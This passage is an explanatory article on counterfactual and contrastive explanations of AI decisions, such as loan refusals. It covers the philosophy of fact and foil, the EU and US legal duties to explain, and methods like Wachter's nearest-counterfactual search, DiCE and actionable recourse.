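# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations of AI decisions, and whether explanations help people

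## Why people want AI decisions explained

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use AI systems to score borrowers, suggest diagnoses, rank job applicants and estimate the risk of reoffending. The people who use these systems and the people affected by the decisions often cannot tell why a system produced its output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops and tests ways to make AI outputs understandable to people. XAI researchers have developed several kinds of explanation, including the counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the system to give a different output. Researchers need experiments to find out whether any kind of explanation helps the people who receive it.

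Take an invented loan application. A woman with an income of $52,000 asks a bank for $20,000. The bank's system estimates the probability that she will repay, and it approves anyone at 80% or above. The average applicant gets 85%. She gets 74%, and the bank turns her down. It could explain that one decision to her in three ways:

- With a feature attribution, which is a score for each input feature that says how much it contributed to the output: income −7 points, existing debts −6, four years in the same job +2.
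- With a causal explanation, a "because" statement: the bank refused the loan because her income was too low.
- With a counterfactual explanation: with an income of $60,000, she would have got the loan.

All three explanations can be true of the same system, but she learns something different from each. From the scores, she learns that her debts mattered almost as much as her income, but not how far either would have to change. The "because" statement gives her a reason without an amount. The counterfactual gives her an income target but leaves out her debts, although paying some of them off might also have secured the loan. Only the counterfactual points directly to recourse, meaning what a person can do to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one, though she may not be able to earn another $8,000. It is also close to what philosophers call a contrastive explanation,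 which answers "why this outcome rather than that one?" by citing only what makes the difference between the two.

### Trained models and why they are opaque

The bank's staff may be no more able than the applicant to explain why she was rejected, because nobody wrote the rule that rejected her. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, in this case records of past loans that show who repaid. A learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the model's predictions fit those records well.

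Some models are simple enough, even after training, for a person to follow their actual decision rule. These are called interpretable models. One example is a scorecard that adds 20 points for a steady job and subtracts 15 for a missed payment, since a clerk can calculate any score by hand.

Many of the most accurate models are far more complex than a scorecard. Random forests and XGBoost, two common choices for tables of customer data, combine the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. A deep neural network, the usual choice for images and text, passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, often with millions of parameters or far more. An engineer with access can inspect all of these numbers, but none of them stands for "income too low", and the effect of income on the output may depend on the applicant's debts, payment history and everything else in the file. This is why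 such models are usually called black boxes.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a second procedure applied to a model that is already trained. Many of these procedures only need to feed inputs into the model and record the outputs, so they work on any type of model. Some describe the model's behaviour as a whole (global explanations) and others describe a single output (local explanations). The three answers to the loan applicant are all local. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out the irony that researchers respond to one complex algorithm by putting another on top of it. Now both the model and the explanation can be wrong, and a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe a model that is working as its developers intended. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is rarely a problem with an interpretable model,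 since the model's rule itself serves as the explanation.

Even a faithful explanation of a model may not answer the applicant's question. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and explaining the model answers only the first. A model can predict well from factors that correlate with the real causes. A postcode, for example, might help to predict missed payments without causing any, so an applicant who moved house could change the model's output without changing her ability to repay. Martens and colleagues say that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart, so it seems unwise to expect a rejected borrower to do so unaided.

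### From MYCIN to DARPA's programme

People wanted explanations from AI systems well before the systems became black boxes. MYCIN, a medical program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to diagnose bloodstream infections, could list the rules that contributed to a diagnosis. Human experts had supplied those rules, so the explanation was a readable trace of the program's steps. SOPHIE, an electronics tutoring program from the same era, could explain its fault-finding in qualitative terms, but a numerical circuit simulator did the underlying work, so the explanations did not fully match the calculations.

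In 1983 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed a "comprehensibility postulate", the principle that the results of machine learning should be interpretable in natural language. Neural networks clearly did not meet this standard, so in the 1990s researchers began to build readable approximations of trained networks. In 1995, for example, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik extracted decision trees from them, which was post-hoc explanation in the modern sense. Martens and colleagues trace the later term XAI (explainable AI) to a programme that began in 2017 at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The programme aimed to produce models that users could understand without a large loss of performance. Public worry in the 2010s about racial and other bias in criminal sentencing and credit scoring probably added to the demand for explanations.

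### What explanations are for, and whom they serve

Martens and colleagues identify at least five purposes for explaining AI decisions. An explanation may make managers and users more willing to accept and adopt a system by showing that it relies on patterns they recognise as sensible. It may justify an individual decision to the customer it affects. It may expose faulty reasoning while the system is in use, so that someone can correct the output. It may help developers improve the model or its training data; in one well-known case, an image classifier had learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on the horse photographs. Over a longer period, explanations may also teach everyone involved about the business, the model or the world.

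These purposes set different standards of success, and the aims of acceptance and error-catching can conflict. An explanation meant to win acceptance succeeds if it reassures the user, whether or not the system was right. To help catch errors, an explanation has to make the user less willing to follow the system specifically when it is wrong. A persuasive explanation of bad advice would meet the first standard but encourage over-reliance, the habit of following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. A finding that "explanations increase trust" can therefore be good or bad news, depending on how often the system errs and whether users place the added trust in its correct advice.

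The right explanation depends on its audience as much as its purpose. Developers need to find faults in a model. Decision-makers, such as doctors and loan officers, need to know when to follow the system's advice. Decision subjects, the people the system makes decisions about, want to understand, dispute or reverse an outcome. Regulators and auditors check whether a system complies with the law, usually across many cases, and need documents to support their findings.

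How useful an explanation of a loan decision is depends on who receives it. A developer who sees feature scores for ten thousand applicants may notice that the model gives weight to a meaningless account number, and fix the model. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives 20 such scores, computed with the popular method SHAP, and cannot interpret them. The officer believes that low income is the only good reason to refuse a loan, and so distrusts the model and ignores it, although it would have improved the bank's lending. A counterfactual explanation, such as that the loan would have been approved with an income of $60,000, suits the applicant well enough. It is close to useless to a regulator who suspects discrimination, because one applicant's target doesn't show whether the system sets the same target for men and women. The bank may also dislike it, since every such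 statement reveals part of its lending policy. This is a bigger problem in fraud detection, where telling customers that a round sum or a sudden overseas transfer triggered an alert also tells fraudsters what to avoid.

For this reason, Martens and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it fits the recipient's mental model, meaning their existing picture of how the system behaves, rather than by an abstract definition of a good explanation. That fit varies with the person, the goal and the setting.

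### How explanations go wrong

Bad explanations fall into recognisable kinds, even if there is no single standard for a good one. Martens and colleagues name seven kinds and give an example of each from credit scoring.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation does not match the model or the data | It cites job stability, which the model does not use |
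| Irrelevant | It does not fit the recipient's needs, or has too much or too little detail | It cites every available feature, though most had no effect on the decision |
| Unstable | The same model and data yield different explanations | Two runs of approximate SHAP with different random seeds pick out different features |
| Incoherent | It is too complex or unclear, or clashes with the recipient's beliefs for no visible reason | A lay applicant receives SHAP scores as the reason for a refusal |
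| Revealing | It exposes personal or proprietary information | A counterfactual gives away the bank's income threshold |
| Unnecessary | The recipient has no use for it | An applicant receives the top 100 features, when $200 more income would have been enough |
| Cherry-picked | It shows some reasons and hides others | The bank cites income, job tenure and loan size, and withholds the fact that the system would have approved a man |

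Counterfactuals appear on both sides of this table. A short one solves the problem of the useless list of 100 features, but counterfactuals also leak the threshold and let a bank hide the role of gender. The bank in the example can cherry-pick without lying because many counterfactuals are usually true of the same decision, and whoever issues the explanation chooses among them.

Several of the harms that Martens and colleagues describe come from that freedom to choose. After a crash, the maker of a self-driving car might blame the road surface and human error, which both contributed, and leave out a delay in the braking system. Other harms can occur without bad intent. Someone who requests repeated explanations of one patient's diagnosis and combines them with public facts may work out who the patient is and what condition they have. Explanations can also waste money. If a card company spent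 one cent on computing an explanation for each of 100 million daily transactions, it would spend $1 million a day, mostly to tell customers why it had taken no action.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* uses constructed cases to show that these faults are possible and that they differ in kind, so a method could fix one without fixing the others. Only tests can show how common each fault is in real systems.

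### Legal duties to explain

The law sometimes requires companies to explain automated decisions. In the leading European Union case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK in the court papers. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. D&B went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the judges found that this was not enough for her to understand how it had reached her score.

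D&B then supplied nothing more, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and CK sued again. According to the information D&B had sent her, CK's credit standing was very good, but she had lost the contract because an assessment rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked an expert what D&B ought to hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. D&B would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which ruled on 27 February 2025.

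In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to a fully automated decision has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly and briefly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The company cannot meet this duty by sending a complicated formula or a full description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.

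For credit profiling, the judges said a national court could instead find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have produced a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment doesn't use the term, and the ruling gives the technique unusually direct legal support. But it doesn't require lenders to use counterfactuals. The judgment only describes what a court could accept, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says such information "could in particular be appropriate".

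According to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. Contesting a decision requires different information from seeking recourse. An applicant who hopes to succeed next year needs a target, while one who believes the bank was wrong this year needs to know what information it used and how that information affected the decision. Telling her about her income will not help if the real problem was an outdated address. The words "actually applied" also amount to a legal demand for faithfulness, and CK's own case shows why someone might want a faithful explanation.

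Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would expose its trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

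Although the phone operator refused the contract, the duty applied to D&B because of an earlier judgment. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Without that ruling, a scoring company could have argued that it only supplied a number.

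The GDPR right leaves a gap where a person makes the final decision with real discretion, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers part of it. People can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation when it has used the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 86*). The organisation must explain what part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are high-risk, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already grants the right, so the GDPR comes first. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation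 BEUC calls for official guidelines requiring explanations to contain enough for a consumer to spot a breach of the law and file a complaint. It warns that the right could otherwise become a formality.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes practical effect. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk. By these dates, the right to an explanation already exists, but the high-risk category it depends on takes legal effect sixteen months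 later. If a system is already on the market before the high-risk rules apply, the Act covers its operators only once its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030. Read literally, the Act could let a bank keep an old scoring model outside Article 86 for years.

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether or not a computer was involved. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must send an adverse-action notice with the specific principal reasons, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally give up to four standard reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance on these notices for lenders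 that use complex algorithms, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. The CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other documents, according to the agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The CFPB did not dispute the content of any of these documents in its withdrawal notice, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*.

The duty itself is in Regulation B and remained after the guidance ended. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, effective 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes: the end of liability for policies that are neutral on their face but have discriminatory effects, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. The list does not include notices, and the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026) tells its customers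 that the notice requirements are unchanged. Such a notice is essentially a list of "because" statements. An American borrower learns that her card balances were too high, but the lender does not have to tell her in the notice how low they would have had to be.

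## Why contrastive explanations were expected to suit people

Suppose a bank tells a borrower that it refused her a loan because her credit card balances were too high. The reason may be true, but it doesn't help if she wants to know why the bank lent to her brother, who has the same balances, and not to her. Philosophers and psychologists studied this difference between a true reason and a useful answer long before most XAI researchers took an interest in it. Their work supplied the main argument for giving people contrastive explanations of AI decisions.

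### Fact and foil

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton held that explaining an event means giving its cause. But most events have too many causes to list. The philosopher David Lewis gives the example of a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Anyone explaining the crash has to choose among these causes, and Lipton thought one can tell from the question itself which to choose.

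People who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?" P, the fact, is what happened, and Q, the foil, is the alternative they have in mind. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer names a cause of P that had no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. Lipton illustrates this in *Making a Difference* with paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. If Smith has paresis and Jones does not, Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had syphilis, even though it caused Smith's paresis either way.

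The explanation depends on the foil. In another of Lipton's examples, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It can't explain why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not, but a failure to store food might.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) give an everyday example in *Explainable AI*, a paper mostly about whom researchers build explanations for. Mr Jones opened a window, and someone explains that he was hot. That is a good answer for a listener who expected him to leave the window shut, but not for one who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot was just as good a reason to do that. This second listener needs to hear something like "the air conditioning was broken". A third listener may wonder why Mr Jones got up when Ms Smith was sitting closer to the window. "He was hot" doesn't answer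 that question either, because it leaves out Ms Smith, who may not have felt the heat.

Lewis had proposed a slightly different test, which was to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. For example, he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objected that Oxford might have invited him too. In that case the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose Monash. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the two cases. A bank could make the same mistake if it explained a refusal by citing low income to an applicant whose equally paid colleague got a loan.

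Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, two philosophers of science, sort why-questions into four types, which carry over to the loan applicant:

| Type of question | The applicant's version | What the answer has to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did the bank refuse me? | The whole chain of causes |
| Contrast within one case | Why did it refuse me rather than approve me? | What stood between her and approval |
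| Contrast between cases | Why did it refuse me and approve my colleague? | A relevant difference between the two applicants |
| Contrast over time | Why did it refuse me this year, after approving me last year? | A relevant change in her file or in the system |

Some philosophers don't accept that all why-questions are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber think people ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity, with no foil in mind, and ask contrastive ones when something surprises them. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that a full answer to Temple's version would have to explain both P and the absence of Q, which is more than the person wants to know. XAI researchers can leave this dispute open, because a rejected applicant who asks for an explanation usually expected, or at least hoped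 for, a different result.

### Choosing one or two causes

The psychologist Denis Hilton added an account of what people leave out when they explain. *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (Hilton, 1991) restates his theory from the year before that every why-question has an implicit "rather than". People treat whatever the fact and the foil share as background, and offer what differs as "the" explanation. Hilton's example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. The war between the two countries was a necessary condition, but it doesn't explain why the United States dropped the bomb rather than defeating Japan by conventional means, since they would have been at war either way. If the question is why the United States dropped a bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 it had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

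The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this research to XAI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He reports that a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident contain over 20 events and 30 causes, but that people cite only a few of them. They favour abnormal causes, so faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger shuttle explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, which is present at every launch. An experiment by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon directly supports the role of contrast. People asked to describe robots mentioned more features overall, while those asked to explain why the robots belonged to a category picked out the features that set the categories apart.

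Miller argues that contrastive explanations suit AI because they are shorter than full causal accounts and the explainer can give them without knowing every cause. The foil, which is the alternative the person asks about, also shows which part of the system they don't understand. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of causes would not help the owner much, because many of them also keep the engine running, and removing one might stop the car. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

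Users of automated systems ask contrastive questions. MYCIN, the 1970s medical program, accepted "why didn't you do X?" as a query, and Brian Lim and Anind Dey later found that "why not?" questions were common among users of software that responds to their surroundings. These findings show that people want contrastive answers, but not that getting one helps them understand a system better.

### Which events people mentally undo

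Counterfactual explanations draw on related research into how people imagine that things could have gone differently. People seem to do this as part of ordinary causal judgement. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate or miss it. Participants looked along the path the second ball would have taken without the collision.

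People can't mentally replay every event, so they imagine some happening differently more readily than others. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants the story of a man who died when a truck hit his car on the way home, and asked them to complete an "if only" sentence as a member of his family would. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in the other he had left work early. Participants tended to change the unusual detail in their version. When asked to sympathise with the truck driver's family instead, people more often changed the truck driver's actions.

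People find it easier to imagine undoing recent events than distant ones, and controllable events than uncontrollable ones. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues used a story about a man whose wife died because several delays made him late getting home. Participants overwhelmingly imagined undoing his decision to stop at a bar rather than delays such as traffic, wherever the stop came in the sequence. Social norms also matter. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne varied the man's reasons for stopping, and people were more likely to blame an inappropriate one, such as buying a burger.

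According to Byrne, a psychologist at Trinity College Dublin, counterfactual thoughts help people explain the past and prepare for the future. Someone who thinks "if only I had left earlier" can plan to leave earlier tomorrow. These thoughts also contribute to regret and blame.

This gives some reason to expect that a rejected borrower can use the explanation "with an income of $60,000, you would have got the loan". It also suggests that the choice of feature matters. Telling her that she would have got the loan if she had been ten years older doesn't give her a plan for getting one, although it might help her complain about age discrimination.

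### How contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ

Writers on XAI often use "counterfactual" and "contrastive" interchangeably. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, a paper with the same title as Lipton's, distinguishes them using structural causal models. Such a model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. Roughly, a set of values is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold: the values and the outcome actually occurred, the outcome would not have occurred under some other values, and nothing in the set is superfluous. A counterfactual explanation reports the second condition by naming a change to the input that would have changed the output.

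A contrastive explanation accounts for why one outcome, the fact P, occurred instead of another, the foil Q. Miller writes Lipton's condition in terms of two events. Event *c* is a cause of P, and event *c′* would have been a cause of Q but did not occur. The explanation is the difference between *c* and *c′*.

An imaginary classifier from Miller's survey, which sorts images of arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders), shows how the two can come apart. It works from this table:

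| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | 2 |
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | 0 |

Suppose the system labels an image "bee". One true counterfactual is that it would have labelled the animal a fly if it had two wings and no stinger. This doesn't help someone who asked why the system didn't call it a spider, because the relevant difference there is the number of legs. The contrastive answer to "why a bee rather than a fly?" is that this animal has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. From that answer, you can't tell how the system would label a four-winged animal without a stinger, which fits no row of the table. Similarly, a bank could truthfully tell the applicant that her colleague earns more and has no debts, and she still wouldn't know whether paying off her own debts would be enough.

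The difference is easy to miss in lending because the system has only two outputs. Any change that overturns a refusal produces an approval, which is probably the foil the applicant had in mind. She can then work out the contrast herself by comparing her actual income with the target.

In *Contrastive explanation*, the journal version of the same paper, Miller (2021) says that most methods for answering "why not?" questions are counterfactual and do not explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. He concedes that this may be trivial for the algorithm but considers it crucial for the person. He also knew of no XAI work on "bi-factual" questions, which compare two outcomes that both occurred. Doctors in intensive care had asked for something like this when they wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

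A real comparison case could also make it harder for a bank to cherry-pick among counterfactuals. Lipton noticed a similar problem in everyday questions. If we ask what would have been different had there been no famine, there are too many possible answers. Naming a comparison case narrows them, because we hold fixed everything the two cases share. But it rarely leaves only one answer, since two loan applicants, for example, may differ in dozens of features. Lipton admits that real cases seldom differ in only one cause, and that his account doesn't yet say what to cite when they differ in several.

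### From human conversation to AI systems

Miller argues that people seem "cognitively wired" to process contrastive explanations, so lay users should find them more intuitive and more valuable. Most of his evidence comes from people explaining everyday events, and in 2018 he knew of no studies that had used human biases to choose which causes an AI explanation should cite. His argument therefore depends on several assumptions about what happens when the explanation comes from software.

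The software has to identify the foil, and people rarely state it. Someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may want to know why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window instead, or why Michael didn't open it. Listeners usually work this out from wording and tone. A program could ask, or it could assume that the foil is the normal case, for example by comparing a patient diagnosed with glaucoma to typical people without the disease. If it assumes the wrong foil, its answer will be true but useless.

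People also adapt their explanations to the listener. In an experiment reported in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, speakers explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the person asking knew about it. Hilton holds that explanations follow the rules of conversation, so they should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. A bank's standard letter doesn't adjust to what a borrower knows or let her ask follow-up questions. Short explanations also rely on shared background knowledge. People can explain a fire without mentioning oxygen because everyone knows it is in the air. Few borrowers know what is normal inside a credit model, so they may guess wrongly about what the explanation leaves out.

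People also tend to prefer simple explanations. Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. They chose the single disease when they had no information on how common the diseases were. Many still chose it when they had information that made the combination more likely, and they switched only when the combination was much more likely. If people judge AI explanations in the same way, they may prefer a single reason to an accurate account of five interacting features. Short explanations may also teach them less. In an experiment that Todd Kulesza and colleagues ran with a song recommender, people understood the system most accurately when the explanations were correct and complete, though these explanations took more effort.

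An explanation can also satisfy people without being accurate. Miller says that when the aim is to win trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause. Such an explanation would help win acceptance but make errors harder to catch.

### Predictions that experiments can check

If Lipton and Hilton are right about the foil, the alternative outcome a person has in mind, people should understand a decision better when the explanation cites a cause that distinguishes it from their foil than when it cites an equally true cause common to both. Researchers can test this by giving all participants the same foil and varying only the cause the explanation cites.

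A short contrastive answer should also take less effort to use than a full list of feature scores, without making people less accurate about the decision they asked about. It is less certain to teach them anything about other decisions. Joseph Williams and colleagues found that people who explained categories to themselves while learning them became better at classifying typical cases and worse at exceptions. Experimenters therefore need to test participants on new cases, including unusual ones.

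Comparing counterfactual with causal explanations can help separate the effect of contrast from the effect of naming a change. In a yes-or-no decision, even a causal explanation such as "because your income was too low" contrasts refusal with approval. If contrast is all that matters, this explanation should help about as much as a counterfactual. If people benefit from knowing what change would reverse the decision, the counterfactual should help more, especially when they have to say what the applicant should change. The research on mental undoing also suggests that people should find an explanation more helpful when it names a feature they can control than one they can't, even when changing either feature would reverse the decision.

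Experimenters also have to measure satisfaction separately from understanding, and include cases where the system is wrong. If counterfactuals raise people's satisfaction ratings but not their accuracy, the reason could be that people like simple and familiar explanations.

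## How counterfactual explanations are computed

Many changes to a loan application would turn a refusal into an approval, so a program that produces counterfactual explanations needs a rule for choosing which change to present. The usual rule is to choose the smallest change that reverses the decision. Methods differ in how they measure the size of a change and in which changes they rule out.

### Searching for the nearest approved case

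Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method that many later ones build on. It starts with a trained model, f, and a person's data, x. The program searches for an altered case, x′, that gets the desired output, y′, and is as close to x as possible. It does this by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is the squared gap between the output for the altered case and the desired output. The second is the distance between the altered case and the real one. λ (lambda) sets the weight of the gap relative to the distance. The search can use the same kind of optimiser that trained the model, but it adjusts the person's data and leaves the model's parameters fixed.

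The distance has to put dollars, years and exam marks on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |change in the feature| / MAD of the feature

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of income is the median gap between people's incomes and the median income in the data. Measured against the MAD, a $10,000 change counts as smaller when incomes vary more widely.

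Suppose a bank calculates a score as 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who reaches 1. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 20 scores 0. She could reach 1 by earning 20 more or by owing 10 less. If the MAD of income is 10, the distances are as follows:

| Change | Distance if the MAD of debt is 4 | Distance if the MAD of debt is 6 |
|---|---|---|
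| Income rises from 40 to 60 | 20 / 10 = 2.0 | 20 / 10 = 2.0 |
| Debt falls from 20 to 10 | 10 / 4 = 2.5 | 10 / 6 = 1.7 |

In the first case, the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of $60,000, and in the second, with debts of $10,000. The choice of distance determines which reason she hears, since her file and the bank's formula are the same in both cases and only the spread of other people's debts has changed.

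The result also depends on λ. In the first case, with λ at 10, the search stops at an income of $58,000 and a score of 0.9, because raising the income further would increase the distance term more than it would reduce the error term. With λ at 100, it stops at $59,800. The program therefore keeps raising λ and searching again until the output is close enough to the target.

Wachter and colleagues add up absolute changes because squared changes favour many small adjustments. If the program squared each scaled change in the first case, it would produce a counterfactual in which the applicant earns about $12,200 more and owes about $3,900 less. With absolute changes, making the whole change in one feature gives the smallest total.

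They showed how the choice of distance changes the counterfactual, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For each student, they looked for input values that would have given an average prediction. For a white student with a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, unscaled squared distance produced an impossible GPA of 8.4 and an LSAT score of 20.6. The MAD-based distance left the GPA at 2.7 and gave an LSAT score of 34.9.

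The network stored race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first searches returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the student's actual data. For the black students, the explanations then took the form "if your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'", which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it is only one of the ways to change the output.

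### Fewer changes and more realistic ones

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the desired output for the altered case. Researchers also measure several other qualities. The definitions below follow *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) and *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), though the exact formulas vary between papers.

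| Quality | What it describes | A common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How small the change is | Distance between the real case and the altered one |
| Sparsity | How few features change | Number of features altered |
| Plausibility | How realistic the altered case is | Average distance from the altered case to the most similar real cases in the training data |
| Diversity | How much several counterfactuals for one person differ | Average distance between each pair of them |

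Sparsity is hard to optimise directly because the number of changed features is a whole number, which gives the search no useful gradient. Mothilal and colleagues instead make each counterfactual sparser after generating it. Their program resets slightly changed numerical features to their original values, one at a time, for as long as the decision stays reversed. This shortens the explanation but makes a set of counterfactuals less varied.

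A counterfactual can be close to the applicant's case and still be unrealistic, so plausibility needs a separate safeguard. For example, a program that changes each feature independently could produce a counterfactual in which the applicant gains a degree and becomes younger. Some methods avoid this by moving the applicant's features towards those of real people who were approved. Others train a second model to compress the data into a few underlying dimensions, and search only among the cases that model can reconstruct. However, realistic cases may be further away, and an applicant who is unlike most past customers may have few nearby. The results also depend on the quality of the data or the second model.

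### Several counterfactuals at once

A single counterfactual shows only one of the applicant's options. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), therefore searches for several together. It minimises the average output error plus the average distance from the person's original data, minus a diversity score.

DiCE calculates the diversity score from a table of similarities, where the similarity of two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). The score is the determinant of this table. For two counterfactuals it equals 1 minus the square of their similarity, so two identical ones score 0. If the debt MAD is 4, the income and debt options from the example are 4.5 apart on the MAD scale and would score about 0.97.

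DiCE also replaces the squared error. If a model approves anyone whose predicted probability is above 50%, a squared error with a target of 100% pushes the search far beyond what the applicant needs. DiCE's error falls to zero at a probability of about 73%, which leaves a margin above the threshold without pushing the search towards 100%.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid, even when they requested ten at a time, while methods without a diversity term produced more duplicates and failures. On one loan dataset, DiCE's sets were up to eleven times as diverse as those from the other methods. Its counterfactuals were also further from the person's original data, because a varied set has to include more distant options.

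A varied set of counterfactuals can still include changes a person can't make. In one test case, the model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job would earn no more than $50,000. DiCE returned four ways to get the higher prediction, one of which changed her into a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. DiCE lets the user hold features constant or limit their range, but someone has to supply those limits.

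Mothilal and colleagues also estimated how well the counterfactuals convey the model's behaviour near the person's case. They used a simple program in place of human readers. It predicted the model's output for new cases by checking whether each was closer to the original case or to one of the counterfactuals. With at most ten counterfactuals, the program was about as accurate as LIME, a feature-attribution method that fits a simple formula to 5,000 sampled cases. Its accuracy estimates what a perfectly consistent reader could infer, and they presented the work as groundwork for experiments with people.

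### Changes that a person can make

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) describes a program that considers only actions a person could take, so age cannot change, education can only rise, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. Among the permitted actions that reverse the decision, the program picks the least difficult, with difficulty based on how far the person would move in the ranking of the population. One of the paper's formulas treats moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income as easier than moving from the 90th to the 95th.

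The program returns a list of options called a flipset. For one person refused credit, the options included raising the latest payment from $0 to $790 and having a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one.

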